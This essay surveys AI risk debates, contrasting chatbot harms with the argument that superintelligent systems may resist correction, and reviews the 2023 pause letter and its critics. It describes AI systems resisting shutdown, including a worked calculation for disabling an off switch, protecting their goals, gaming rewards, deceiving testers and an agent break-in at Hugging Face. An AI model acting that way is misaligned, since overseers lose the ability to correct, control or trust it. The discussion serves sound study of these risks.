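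Bender and colleagues were right about bias and about readers treating fluent text as if someone meant it. Their doubts about where larger models would lead have held up less well. They suspected that high scores on language tests came from shortcuts and that the field was going "down the garden path". Later models, trained in more ways, wrote working software and solved unfamiliar games.

### What most of these harms have in common

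None of these harms requires human-level ability. The invented court cases came from a lack of ability, and GPT-3 was already capable enough to repeat a stereotype. Most of the harms have victims who can come forward and a company or user who may be held responsible. People can also observe the harms after a product's release and change the product or go to court, whereas the worry about superintelligence is that there may be no chance to correct a mistake.

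| Harm | Victim | Who may be responsible | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | The user, or the user's client | The developer, or a professional who did not check | Better scoring of tests, checking, professional sanctions |
| Emotional dependence | The user and their family | The developer | Age limits, warnings to parents, less flattery |
| Deepfakes | The person shown | The user, developer and platform | Blocking, removal, criminal law |
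| Bias | People treated unfairly | The employer and developer | Audits, discrimination law |
| Use of creative work | Authors and artists | The developer | Licences, copyright law |
| Low-paid data work | The workers | The contractor and developer | Labour standards |
| Fewer entry-level jobs | Applicants whom nobody hired | Nobody in particular | Training, support for new workers |

Jobs are a partial exception. Applicants can rarely tell when they missed out on a job because of AI, and an employer who hires fewer juniors usually breaks no law. Bernard and Hendrix note another exception in the states' suits against OpenAI, which cite not only harm to children but also an incident in which the company's own agents broke into the AI firm Hugging Face. The break-in took far more skill than inventing a citation, and the risk of such attacks grows as models improve.

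### Damage to trust in information

Gradual loss of trust fits the pattern worst. After the EBU study, Barbara Massing, who heads the German broadcaster DW, warned that people might eventually not know what to believe. Her warning was a prediction, since the study measured errors in answers, not trust. At the time, only 7% of online news consumers got news from AI assistants, though The Sofia Globe's *Study* reports 15% for those under 25.

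A loss of trust harms each person a little, and no single company is responsible for it, since the doubt may come from one firm's chatbot, another's image generator and a politician who exploits both. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues tested whether politicians can benefit from such doubt, using more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation kept more support than those who said nothing when the report was in writing, but not when it was on video. That could change as fake video improves. Trust in news was already falling before chatbots existed, so it would be hard to separate their share of any further decline.

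Improving chatbots might make this harm worse. Weidinger and colleagues argued that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people come to rely on it. Suppose someone asks each model 1,000 questions. They soon learn to check the worse model's answers and catch most of its 500 errors, but they stop checking the better model's answers and believe all ten of its mistakes.

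The EBU (2025) wants regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and media pluralism, and independent monitoring of AI assistants to continue. Monitoring would show whether the answers are getting more accurate. To find out whether people still know which answers to believe, researchers would have to follow the same readers for years, ideally comparing them with similar people who don't use chatbots, though such people are getting harder to find.

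## The argument that superintelligence is dangerous

The fear that people could not correct a mistake with superintelligence rests on an argument about goals. In the argument, a developer builds a system far more capable than people, but its goal differs slightly from the intended one. The system is more likely to achieve that goal if it stays switched on and unaltered, so it resists people's attempts to correct it, and it plans well enough to succeed.

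The argument has five steps:

1. People can build systems far more capable than themselves.
2. A capable system does not necessarily have good goals.
3. Training shapes a system's goals only indirectly, so developers may produce a goal they did not intend.
4. For a wide range of goals, a system does better if it keeps running and controls more resources.
5. People may therefore be unable to correct the mistake.

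A "goal" here is the outcome a system uses to rank its possible actions. A system can have a goal without being conscious, feeling anything or hating people.

### From Turing to Carlsmith

By 1951, Alan Turing had concluded that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, was more hopeful. He thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and that it would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

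Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm, because tendencies such as self-protection will appear "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, split the argument into two claims, one about which goals a capable system could have and the other about what it would do to achieve them.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out a complete version of the argument and assigned probabilities to its premises. His argument concerns systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion; that make plans and carry them out; and that model the world accurately enough to represent what they would gain from power over people. Such systems need not be better than people at essentially everything, so the argument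 also covers some that fall short of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming that the ones before it are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
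| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is about 5%, an estimate Carlsmith calls subjective and highly unstable. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five rows would raise it to 12%. A year later Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The rows are more useful than the total because they show where two people disagree. Someone who expects safe systems to be almost as easy to build as unsafe ones might put the third row at 4%, which would cut the total to about 0.5%.

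### Capability and power

Human brains have physical limits that computers do not share. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, and nobody can copy one. Carlsmith cites these differences as reasons to expect that machines could learn, plan and communicate much better than people. Speed alone proves little, since pocket calculators were also much faster than neurons. Chess is better evidence, because machines now play it better than any person.

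Many critics accept that very capable systems are possible but doubt that they would be powerful. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that the word "superintelligence" blurs the difference between capability and power. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Donald Trump, whose power comes from running a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, not from being the best planner on Earth. Like a brilliant person, a brilliant machine might achieve little without money, office or followers.

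This objection is strongest against the idea of a single clever program that takes over from nothing. It is weaker once firms and governments give AI systems bank accounts, control of computer networks and a say in decisions, which they have good commercial reasons to do. Carlsmith points out that the most powerful human actors are groups equipped with technology, and AI systems could also form groups and develop technology.

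### Capability and good goals

Bostrom's first claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A system could be very good at all three and have no goal except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

Some philosophers would reply that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom answers with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man's preference may be irrational, but he could plan flawlessly around it. Likewise, even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, a machine could be excellent at planning but lack what it needs to understand them. In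 *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist.

A more serious difficulty is that showing a system could exist does not show that anyone is likely to build it. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that his orthogonality thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that any particular goal would be easy to instil. Developers do not pick goals at random. Language models also learn from human writing, which is full of human values, and any current chatbot can explain why a machine should not kill people to count sand. But a system could understand what people value without acting on it, as a swindler does. The thesis therefore establishes only that capability alone will not make a system safe, and that safety depends on how developers train it.

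### How training can produce the wrong goal

Developers cannot write a goal directly into a neural network. They reward behaviour that tends to accompany what they want, and the network can learn to produce that behaviour without doing what they want. Carlsmith gives several examples from small systems. Researchers rewarded a program in a boat-racing game for hitting green blocks, and it learned to drive in circles hitting the same ones. Others trained a simulated hand by having people rate its attempts to grasp an object, and it learned to position itself so that it only appeared to the raters to be grasping it. Chatbots that flatter their users have the same fault, because developers rewarded approval as a stand-in for good answers.

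Carlsmith distinguishes this kind of failure from incompetence. A more capable AI system for trading shares will lose less money through bad price forecasts, but if it steals from other accounts to raise its returns, it will also steal more successfully.

Engineers can usually fix such faults, and a firm has every reason to want them fixed, since a system that pursues the wrong goal is a bad product. But engineers have to notice a fault first. People who rate a system's work can reward good behaviour only if they understand what the system did. If they can't follow its work, they may rate a system that hides a problem above one that reports it.

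Tests also cover only a sample of situations. Suppose a system behaves badly in one situation out of 100,000. A thousand varied tests have only about a 1% chance of catching this, while a million uses will produce about ten cases. Discovering a fault through use would be tolerable for most chatbot faults, but not if a single case could leave people unable to correct the system.

### The chess robot

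Omohundro's main example is a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. In a talk on his paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he predicts that a powerful enough version would resist being unplugged, copy itself to other machines and take resources. The robot can't win games while it is switched off, and it would win more of them with more computing power. These reasons have little to do with chess, and Bostrom uses the term instrumental convergence for the general idea that systems with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones.

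A system would also have reason to protect its goal. If engineers changed the chess robot to play draughts, it would win fewer games of chess, so the change would be a loss by the robot's current goal. Bostrom thinks protecting the goal matters more than survival for software, which can copy itself and need not preserve any particular machine. It also obstructs correction more directly than survival does, because correcting a misaligned system means changing its goal. He allows for exceptions, such as when a system might change its own goals to make a promise believable.

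Researchers have seen a simple form of resource-gathering. OpenAI had two teams of programs play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them, but gave neither team a reward for touching the objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with the blocks, and later to lock away the ramps that the seekers used to climb over the barricades. The researchers were not trying to prevent this behavior, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it would be to prevent.

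### Shutdown as a calculation

Suppose a system has one task and ranks its actions only by the probability that it will finish the task. It has a 90% chance of success if it is left running, but there is a 20% chance that its operators will shut it down first, in which case it fails. If the system accepts this risk, its overall chance of success is 72% (0.8 × 0.9). If it disables the off switch, it loses time it needed for the task, which lowers its chance of success from 90% to 85%. The system therefore disables the switch, because doing so gives it a better chance of finishing the task.

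The calculation doesn't depend on what the task is, which is why so many goals lead to the same result. The chance of shutdown, s, only has to exceed about 5.6% for disabling the switch to be the better choice, because 0.9 × (1 − s) is then less than 0.85.

The result depends on some strong assumptions: the system's score counts only the finished task, the system represents the off switch and what the switch does, it has a working way to disable the switch, and it always takes the action with the highest score.

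Changing the first assumption can remove the problem. For example, developers could subtract points for interfering with the switch, and any penalty above 0.13 would make acceptance the better choice. But interference is hard to define. A system that loses points for disabling the switch might instead talk its operators out of pressing it, or leave a copy running elsewhere. Omohundro expects an intelligent system to treat any such barrier as a problem to solve.

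Another approach is to give the system credit for being shut down. If a shutdown scores v, acceptance scores 0.72 + 0.2v, which beats 0.85 when v is above 0.65. But if v is above 0.9, the system does best by getting itself shut down at once. The credit therefore has to fall between 0.65 and 0.9, and in a real system nobody would know the equivalent limits exactly.

A third approach, associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, makes the system uncertain about what people want. Suppose that the operators use the switch only when they realize that the task is not worth finishing, and that the system counts only worthwhile tasks. Disabling the switch now gives 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68, which is less than the 0.72 from leaving it alone, so the system leaves it alone. This works only if the system has reason to trust the operators' judgment. If more than about 24% of shutdowns would be mistakes,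 disabling the switch again gives the higher value.

The assumption that an AI always takes the highest-scoring action is doubtful for today's models, which are often inconsistent and have no explicit table of scores. Omohundro argued that advanced systems would become consistent over time. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles forever and end up no better off, and he argued that a system able to improve itself would remove such inconsistencies. That gives a system a reason to become more consistent, but doesn't show that it would become a single-minded maximizer. Carlsmith tries to avoid the assumption that a system is a maximizer, and needs only a system that plans towards a bad goal and can recognize that power would help achieve it.

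### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun objected in 2019 that intelligence does not create a desire to dominate. As Carlsmith presents the objection, people seek power because evolution favoured ancestors who sought it, and AI systems will not share that history.

Omohundro and Bostrom do not argue that machines will seek power because people do, so this answer, though good against that argument, does not address theirs. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" for this reason. He observes that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, yet people with all sorts of aims do it because trouble with the tax office would get in the way. Carlsmith adds that even unambitious people seek power when it takes little effort. Most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars, though they would never devote their lives to building a billion-dollar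 company.

A stronger form of the objection is that developers can deliberately train against power-seeking, whereas evolution never selected for indifference to power. Carlsmith takes this seriously, and imagines a system that runs an electricity grid and wrongly favours one town, but never considers plans that involve gaining power. Training might produce such a system, but he worries that it would have to understand the world well enough to plan, yet consistently overlook one of the most useful kinds of plan. General reasoning about goals cannot settle how well such training would work.

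Critics have also asked whether a machine's goal means anything outside the task it was built for. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) makes this point about chess programs. A chess program searches only over board positions, so however strong it gets, its search never includes the possibility that its owner will unplug it. This rules out the danger from actual chess programs, but not from agents built on language models, which can operate computers and have been trained on text about off switches.

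Until recently, there was little evidence about real systems. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found many cases of systems exploiting badly chosen rewards, but no public example of an AI system seeking power against its developers' intentions. Researchers have since tested newer models in staged situations, and some models deceived the testers or interfered with an attempt to shut them down. These results show that such behaviour can occur in models trained to be helpful. They are weaker evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary use, because testers often design the situation to bring it out.

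### Whether people could stop it

A system that resists shutdown is dangerous only if it succeeds. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" and a later guide to it, argue that people will have plenty of opportunities to prevent that. In their view, AI does good or harm when organizations put it to use, not when a laboratory develops it. Moving from development to use requires product design, staff training, changes in how firms work and often new laws, all of which take time. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the last century, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known.

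Narayanan and Kapoor also separate control from alignment. A bank does not need to know that a clerk is honest if the clerk can't move large sums alone. Similarly, operators could limit an AI system's access, monitor what it does and cut it off automatically when something looks wrong. They think such control is possible without solving alignment, does not seem especially hard and requires no scientific breakthrough.

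oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, disputes the claim that existing methods will be enough. The bank's controls work because the auditors understand banking at least as well as the clerk. They would work less well on a system whose plans no auditor could follow, and operators might have to use a second AI system as the auditor, which raises the question of whether they can trust that one. Competition also pushes firms to remove limits that slow a product down.

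A capable model can also do harm before anyone deploys it. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a model with a route to the internet is in use, whatever its developer calls it, and that stricter control would have prevented the break-in. That reply is consistent with their theory but makes it much less reassuring, because the slow steps of product design and staff training do not protect against a model that is still in the laboratory.

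Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that machines will far exceed people at tasks that could give a system influence. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The political persuasion experiments in Britain do not settle the second prediction, because people can change their minds about a policy without acting against their own interests. If either prediction proved clearly wrong, Narayanan and Kapoor would have one fewer reason to expect human control to last.

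Their case is strongest on how fast AI will change the economy. It is weaker as a guarantee against loss of control, a risk that depends less on the slowest users than on the least careful one. They acknowledge that their framework may eventually need revision, but they think no one can usefully predict that far ahead. A reviewer in the legal journal Jotwell notes that their argument does not extend to laws against the harms of present systems, such as deepfakes.

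### The intelligence explosion

Good also argued that machine intelligence could improve quickly. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first new generation takes 12 months and each generation doubles the speed of research. If every improvement needs the same amount of work, the generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and even an endless series would take only two years in total. If each improvement needs twice as much work as the last, every generation takes 12 months and there is no explosion. If each needs three times as much, the generations take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows even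 though the researchers keep getting faster.

Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth. METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows that some feedback exists, but not whether it will keep growing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that it will not produce superintelligence, because some obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie outside the systems, and better design cannot remove them. Chip factories and clinical trials, for example, do not speed up in proportion to the planner's intelligence.

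The argument that superintelligence is dangerous does not depend on an intelligence explosion, and Carlsmith says he does not treat a sudden leap as essential. If AI systems improved gradually over thirty years and people handed over more control each year, people could still end up unable to take it back. An explosion would make matters worse by leaving less time to correct the systems after the first signs of trouble. Developers could learn from several generations of weaker systems if progress were slow, but if it were fast, the system that showed the problem might already be too capable to stop.

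### Catastrophe without superintelligence

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) questions the decisive hypothesis, her name for the view that an AI catastrophe has to come from one overwhelmingly capable system. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many smaller harms weaken institutions until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which many minor emissions add up to a major total.

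She illustrates it with an imagined world in 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have taken over networks of household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens constantly, so people trust them less, and that distrust leads governments to watch more. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems requires a machine that exceeds people at everything, but each makes the others harder to deal with. For instance, a government will struggle to manage a blackout if nobody believes what it says.

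The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh puts no probability on it. Its weakest part is the claim that the collapse would be permanent, which is much harder to believe than a serious setback. Europe recovered from the Black Death and two world wars, and she would need to show why this society could not rebuild.

Kasirzadeh's argument does not refute the case that superintelligence is dangerous, since both kinds of catastrophe are possible, but it does undermine the habit of sorting AI risks into two unrelated groups. She cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2023 that his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a co-author of the stochastic parrots paper. He did not consider Gebru's concerns "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, some of the harms that Gebru studies are early stages of a catastrophe. The two kinds of danger could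 also combine, because a public that no longer knows what to believe would struggle to agree to shut down a valuable system.

### Comparison with chatbot harms

The typical harm from a chatbot still differs from the feared harm from superintelligence in ways that matter for policy.

| | Typical chatbot harm | Loss of control over superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | A false or harmful answer, or a user with bad intentions | A capable system pursues a goal that its developers did not intend |
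| **Autonomy needed** | Little or none | A great deal, including long plans and action in the world |
| **Effect of better performance** | Lowers the risk of some harms and raises that of others | Raises the risk unless control improves as well |
| **Warning before serious harm** | Usually, from early victims and complaints | Perhaps from weaker systems, or perhaps none |
| **Reversibility** | Society can recover, though some victims cannot | Possibly none |
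| **Remedy** | Correction after release, lawsuits, regulation | Tests, limits and agreements before anyone builds the system |

The most useful way to tell the two worries apart is by the effect of better performance. A more accurate chatbot invents fewer court cases, so the same work can reduce that harm and make the product more capable. Making a misaligned system more capable makes the problem worse. Generative AI can also do more harm as it improves, since a better image generator makes more convincing deepfakes.

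The two sides disagree most about how much warning society would get. If weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones, society will see many small, recoverable failures first and can prepare. But a system that could tell when people were testing it might behave well until it no longer had to. Good test results would then become weaker evidence of safety as systems improved. They would never be worthless, because a system has to become able to deceive its testers before it is good at it, and clumsy attempts are easier to catch.

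### Biological weapons, mass unemployment and concentrated power

Help with biological weapons begins like a chatbot harm, when a malicious user asks for something and a model answers. The model doesn't need autonomy or an unintended goal. In the other rows of the table, this harm looks more like the danger from superintelligence, because better performance raises the risk, the first serious case might be a pandemic, and nobody could recall a pathogen once it had spread.

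Such a system need not be general either. Kasirzadeh cites a 2022 experiment on chemical weapons, in which researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, set their molecule-designing software to look for toxic molecules. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that they predicted to be toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The software was a narrow generative model that could not hold a conversation. To make a weapon from that list, an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, but a model that could also coach a beginner through the laboratory work would remove part of that obstacle. The useful precautions therefore come before release, as with superintelligence, although companies that sell synthetic DNA can also help by checking their orders.

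Mass unemployment would require AI that can do most paid work, which is closer to AGI than to today's chatbots. It could happen even if nothing went wrong with the AI, because employers would replace workers with systems that did exactly what employers wanted. Better aligned and more reliable systems would speed this up. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the promised new jobs never appear in large numbers, because AI systems also maintain and improve AI systems.

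Governments would have plenty of warning of unemployment, since official statistics would show it month by month, and they could respond with taxes, payments or shorter working weeks. But they might not. Workers can strike because employers need them, so a population whose labour nobody needed would lose one of its main ways to pressure a government.

Concentration of power fits the table worst. The people in charge of a company or a state could use obedient AI systems to take control. Alignment with the developers' intentions would then enable the catastrophe instead of preventing it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) describes this danger. Anyone who seizes power today depends on many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed within three days. Obedient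 AI systems that replaced such people would not refuse unless someone had built in limits on whom they obey.

Safeguards against a takeover by machines could help people take over. A government that allowed only one laboratory to build the most capable systems would have fewer projects to inspect, but it would also put those systems under one management. Davidson and colleagues propose that outsiders check systems for hidden loyalties and that no single group have sole access to the most capable ones. Both measures have to be in place before such systems exist, because afterwards the people who control them would decide whether to allow the check.

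## The 2023 letter calling for a pause

If precautions against superintelligence work only before anyone builds it, someone has to ask for them early. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, made the first such request to reach a mass audience in its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was about two weeks old when the letter came out and already ran the paid version of ChatGPT.

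Some people took the letter for a protest against chatbots because it named the model behind one. WIRED headlined its report *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*. Others remember the letter as a warning about AGI that had little to do with ChatGPT. The second reading is closer to what the drafters thought, but it doesn't describe what they asked for or why many people signed.

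### What the letter asked for

The signatories wanted a pause that was public and verifiable and that included "all key actors". If the companies did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outsiders would audit compliance. The pause would apply only to the race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models", while AI development in general could continue.

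The body of the letter mentions artificial general intelligence once, when it cites an OpenAI statement on the subject. OpenAI had written that leading developers might at some point need to get outside review before training new systems and limit how fast they increased their computing power. FLI replied, "We agree. That point is now." The words "generative", "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" do not appear in the body, and "superintelligence" appears only in a footnote, as the title of Bostrom's book.

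Word counts are weak evidence, since a text can be about something it never names. The letter's four questions are better evidence, and three of them are about systems well beyond the chatbots of 2023. The exception is whether to let machines flood "our information channels with propaganda and untruth", which chatbots could already help to do. Another question is whether to automate away all jobs, even the fulfilling ones. GPT-4 was nowhere near capable of that, and a system that could do it would meet OpenAI's definition of AGI. The other two are about nonhuman minds that might replace people and about losing control of civilization.

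The letter's references are mixed too. One footnote lists 12 works to support the claim that AI can pose profound risks. Seven, including Bostrom's book and Carlsmith's report, are mainly about advanced systems that escape human control. Three are about language models' more immediate effects: "Stochastic Parrots", the taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, and a study of which jobs GPT models could affect. The remaining two connect these concerns. In one, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that present-day AI could make an existential catastrophe more likely. In another footnote, the letter cites the "Sparks" paper as evidence that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks".

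The strongest evidence that FLI was concerned about more than chatbots is that the pause would not have changed the ones already in use, because it only halted training. ChatGPT could have stayed on sale, gained millions more users, and continued to invent court cases and flatter lonely people. FLI did propose measures that would have helped with chatbots, but none of them required a pause. It wanted developers to spend the time making existing systems more accurate and trustworthy, and it called for watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm.

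People who sold generative AI did not necessarily see the letter as an attack on their products. Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, was among more than 1,100 early signatories (Fortune, 2023). His company helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion, which the pause would not have affected.

### Why FLI drew the line at GPT-4

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) gives the organizers' reasoning. FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several nonprofits. Other signatories saw it only when FLI asked them to sign, so the FAQ is good evidence of the drafters' views but not of the other signatories' views.

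FLI assumed that AGI was possible and would come "sooner than many expected", though it admitted that it might be wrong. By AGI it meant systems that could compete with the best people at almost any task, a higher standard than most definitions set. For readers who considered AGI hype, it argued that AI systems were growing more powerful, that nobody knew their upper limit, and that existing ones could already do harm. Its examples included the drug-design software that proposed chemical weapons, and a recent suicide after conversations with a chatbot. FLI used these harms from current systems to justify the pause, as reasons for caution about stronger ones.

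A rule that applied only to AGI might have come too late, because developers cannot know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, and people would then have to agree on whether it was AGI. A limit just above the best existing model takes effect immediately and requires no agreement about definitions. FLI only had to argue that companies should not keep training more capable models before they had a way to judge whether the next one was safe. It did not have to show that GPT-4 was dangerous or that its successor would be AGI.

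The limit also meant that a pause would not have affected most AI researchers and businesses, because few companies could afford to train a model stronger than GPT-4. Russell still had to correct people who thought he had signed a ban on AI research, as he explains in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*.

FLI's precedent was the pause in research on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Biologists halted some experiments in the 1970s, and attendees at a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California agreed on rules for resuming them. This shows that scientists can stop promising work voluntarily. But most of those biologists worked at universities and were not competing for customers, so the example is weaker evidence of whether companies would do the same.

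### Training compute as a measure of power

The letter refers to systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, while the FAQ begins by calling them "larger", which is not the same thing. When asked what "more powerful" meant, FLI said that most researchers considered the total computation used in a training run a good proxy for power, and that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold.

For a language model, researchers usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

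compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Training one with 50 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵. The second model is half the size but uses twice the compute, and it may well be better. A limit on compute might cover this model even though a limit on size would miss it.

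Compute was a reasonable measure for a six-month pause. Developers were building models in similar ways, and among such models, more compute fairly reliably produced better predictions. Nobody can measure a model's capability before training begins, but regulators could estimate its compute from the number of chips and the time a company planned to run them.

The measure became less reliable over several years because developers learned to get more from the same computation. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Yet V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, compared with 86.4% for the original GPT-4. A compute limit set at GPT-4's level would have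 allowed V3. Epoch has also estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier, weaker model.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned of something like this within weeks of the letter. AIwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023) quotes him as saying that the era of giant models was ending and adding, "We'll make them better in other ways." He dismissed scale too early, since companies went on to build much larger training runs, but he was right that models would also improve in other ways. Models now do better partly by computing for longer before they answer, which does not count as training. Changing the software around a model can also raise its scores, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, and no limit on training would prevent that.

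The developers using the most compute are still the most likely to produce something new, which may be why the EU's AI Act and the Sanders–Casar bill both use compute as a measure. But the compute needed to reach a given ability is falling, so a fixed compute threshold covers fewer models of that ability each year.

### The objection that the letter distracted from present harms

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors, whose work the letter cited, objected to it in a reply published on 31 March 2023 through DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They argued that the letter directed attention to imagined "powerful digital minds" and away from harms that companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also argued that describing software as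 a mind makes people trust it too much and hides who is responsible for it, because "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to make clear when people are looking at synthetic media. They also wanted the people most affected, such as artists and the workers who filter violent text, to have a say in decisions about AI.

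Their claim that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" goes too far, and they agreed with its proposal for watermarks. They were right that it doesn't mention data workers or artists. FLI's FAQ, published the same day, listed bias, misinformation, effects on labour and environmental damage as present harms that deserved work, and said that these and the risks of AGI "are not mutually exclusive challenges". The concerns are logically compatible, but legislators have limited time and newspapers limited space, so one could still crowd out another in practice. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether this happens.

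Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, made a similar objection just after the Federal Trade Commission warned companies against exaggerating what their AI could do. She said that talk of hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now", according to the institute.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan went through the letter's questions one by one in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil. They agreed that misinformation, jobs and safety were serious problems but argued that the letter focused on a speculative version of each.

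| Topic | The letter's concern | What Kapoor and Narayanan considered the real problem |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Machines flood the public with propaganda | People rely on wrong answers |
| Jobs | AI does all the work | Companies gain power over workers and use artists' work without paying |
| Safety | People lose control of civilization | Hackers trick assistants into leaking data or taking harmful actions |

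On propaganda, they pointed out that spreading false stories had always been harder than writing them. Careless use was already a problem. The technology site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 personal finance articles, and later found errors in 41 of them. Many invented cases have since appeared in court filings, which supports their view that over-reliance would matter.

They also objected that FLI treated AI as something to contain, like nuclear weapons. Language models are far cheaper to build than a bomb, and the knowledge was widespread. A four-gigabyte model in the same class as GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 laptop. They thought new abilities and risks would come mostly from connecting models to other software, not from making them bigger, so they proposed regulating each application under product-safety and consumer law.

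They were largely right about connecting models to software, as agents later showed, and the states now suing OpenAI rely on consumer law. Their advice works less well when the danger arises during development, as it did in the break-in at Hugging Face. Product law would not have applied to an internal test, and a model running on a 2020 laptop could not have carried out the break-in. Containment may still be possible for new models that run only in a few companies' data centres, even if it is hopeless for old ones that anyone can copy.

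Techdirt quotes Narayanan as calling the long-term dangers "valid long-term concerns" that people had repeatedly used to divert attention from present harms. He therefore disagreed with FLI partly about priorities and partly about whether a pause would help with either kind of problem.

### Yudkowsky and Altman

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, refused to sign for the opposite reason. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that the letter asked for too little and understated the danger. He objected to its phrase "human-competitive" because he was worried about AI that was smarter than people, which he expected to kill everyone. He wanted governments to shut down large training runs worldwide indefinitely, by force if necessary.

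His criticism exposes a weakness in the plan, because six months is unlikely to be long enough to find out how to make a superintelligent system safe if nobody yet knows how, and the companies would then resume. But the letter called for a pause of at least six months, which left room for an extension. FLI conceded in its FAQ that its proposals would take longer, but hoped that a pause would create the political will to carry them out.

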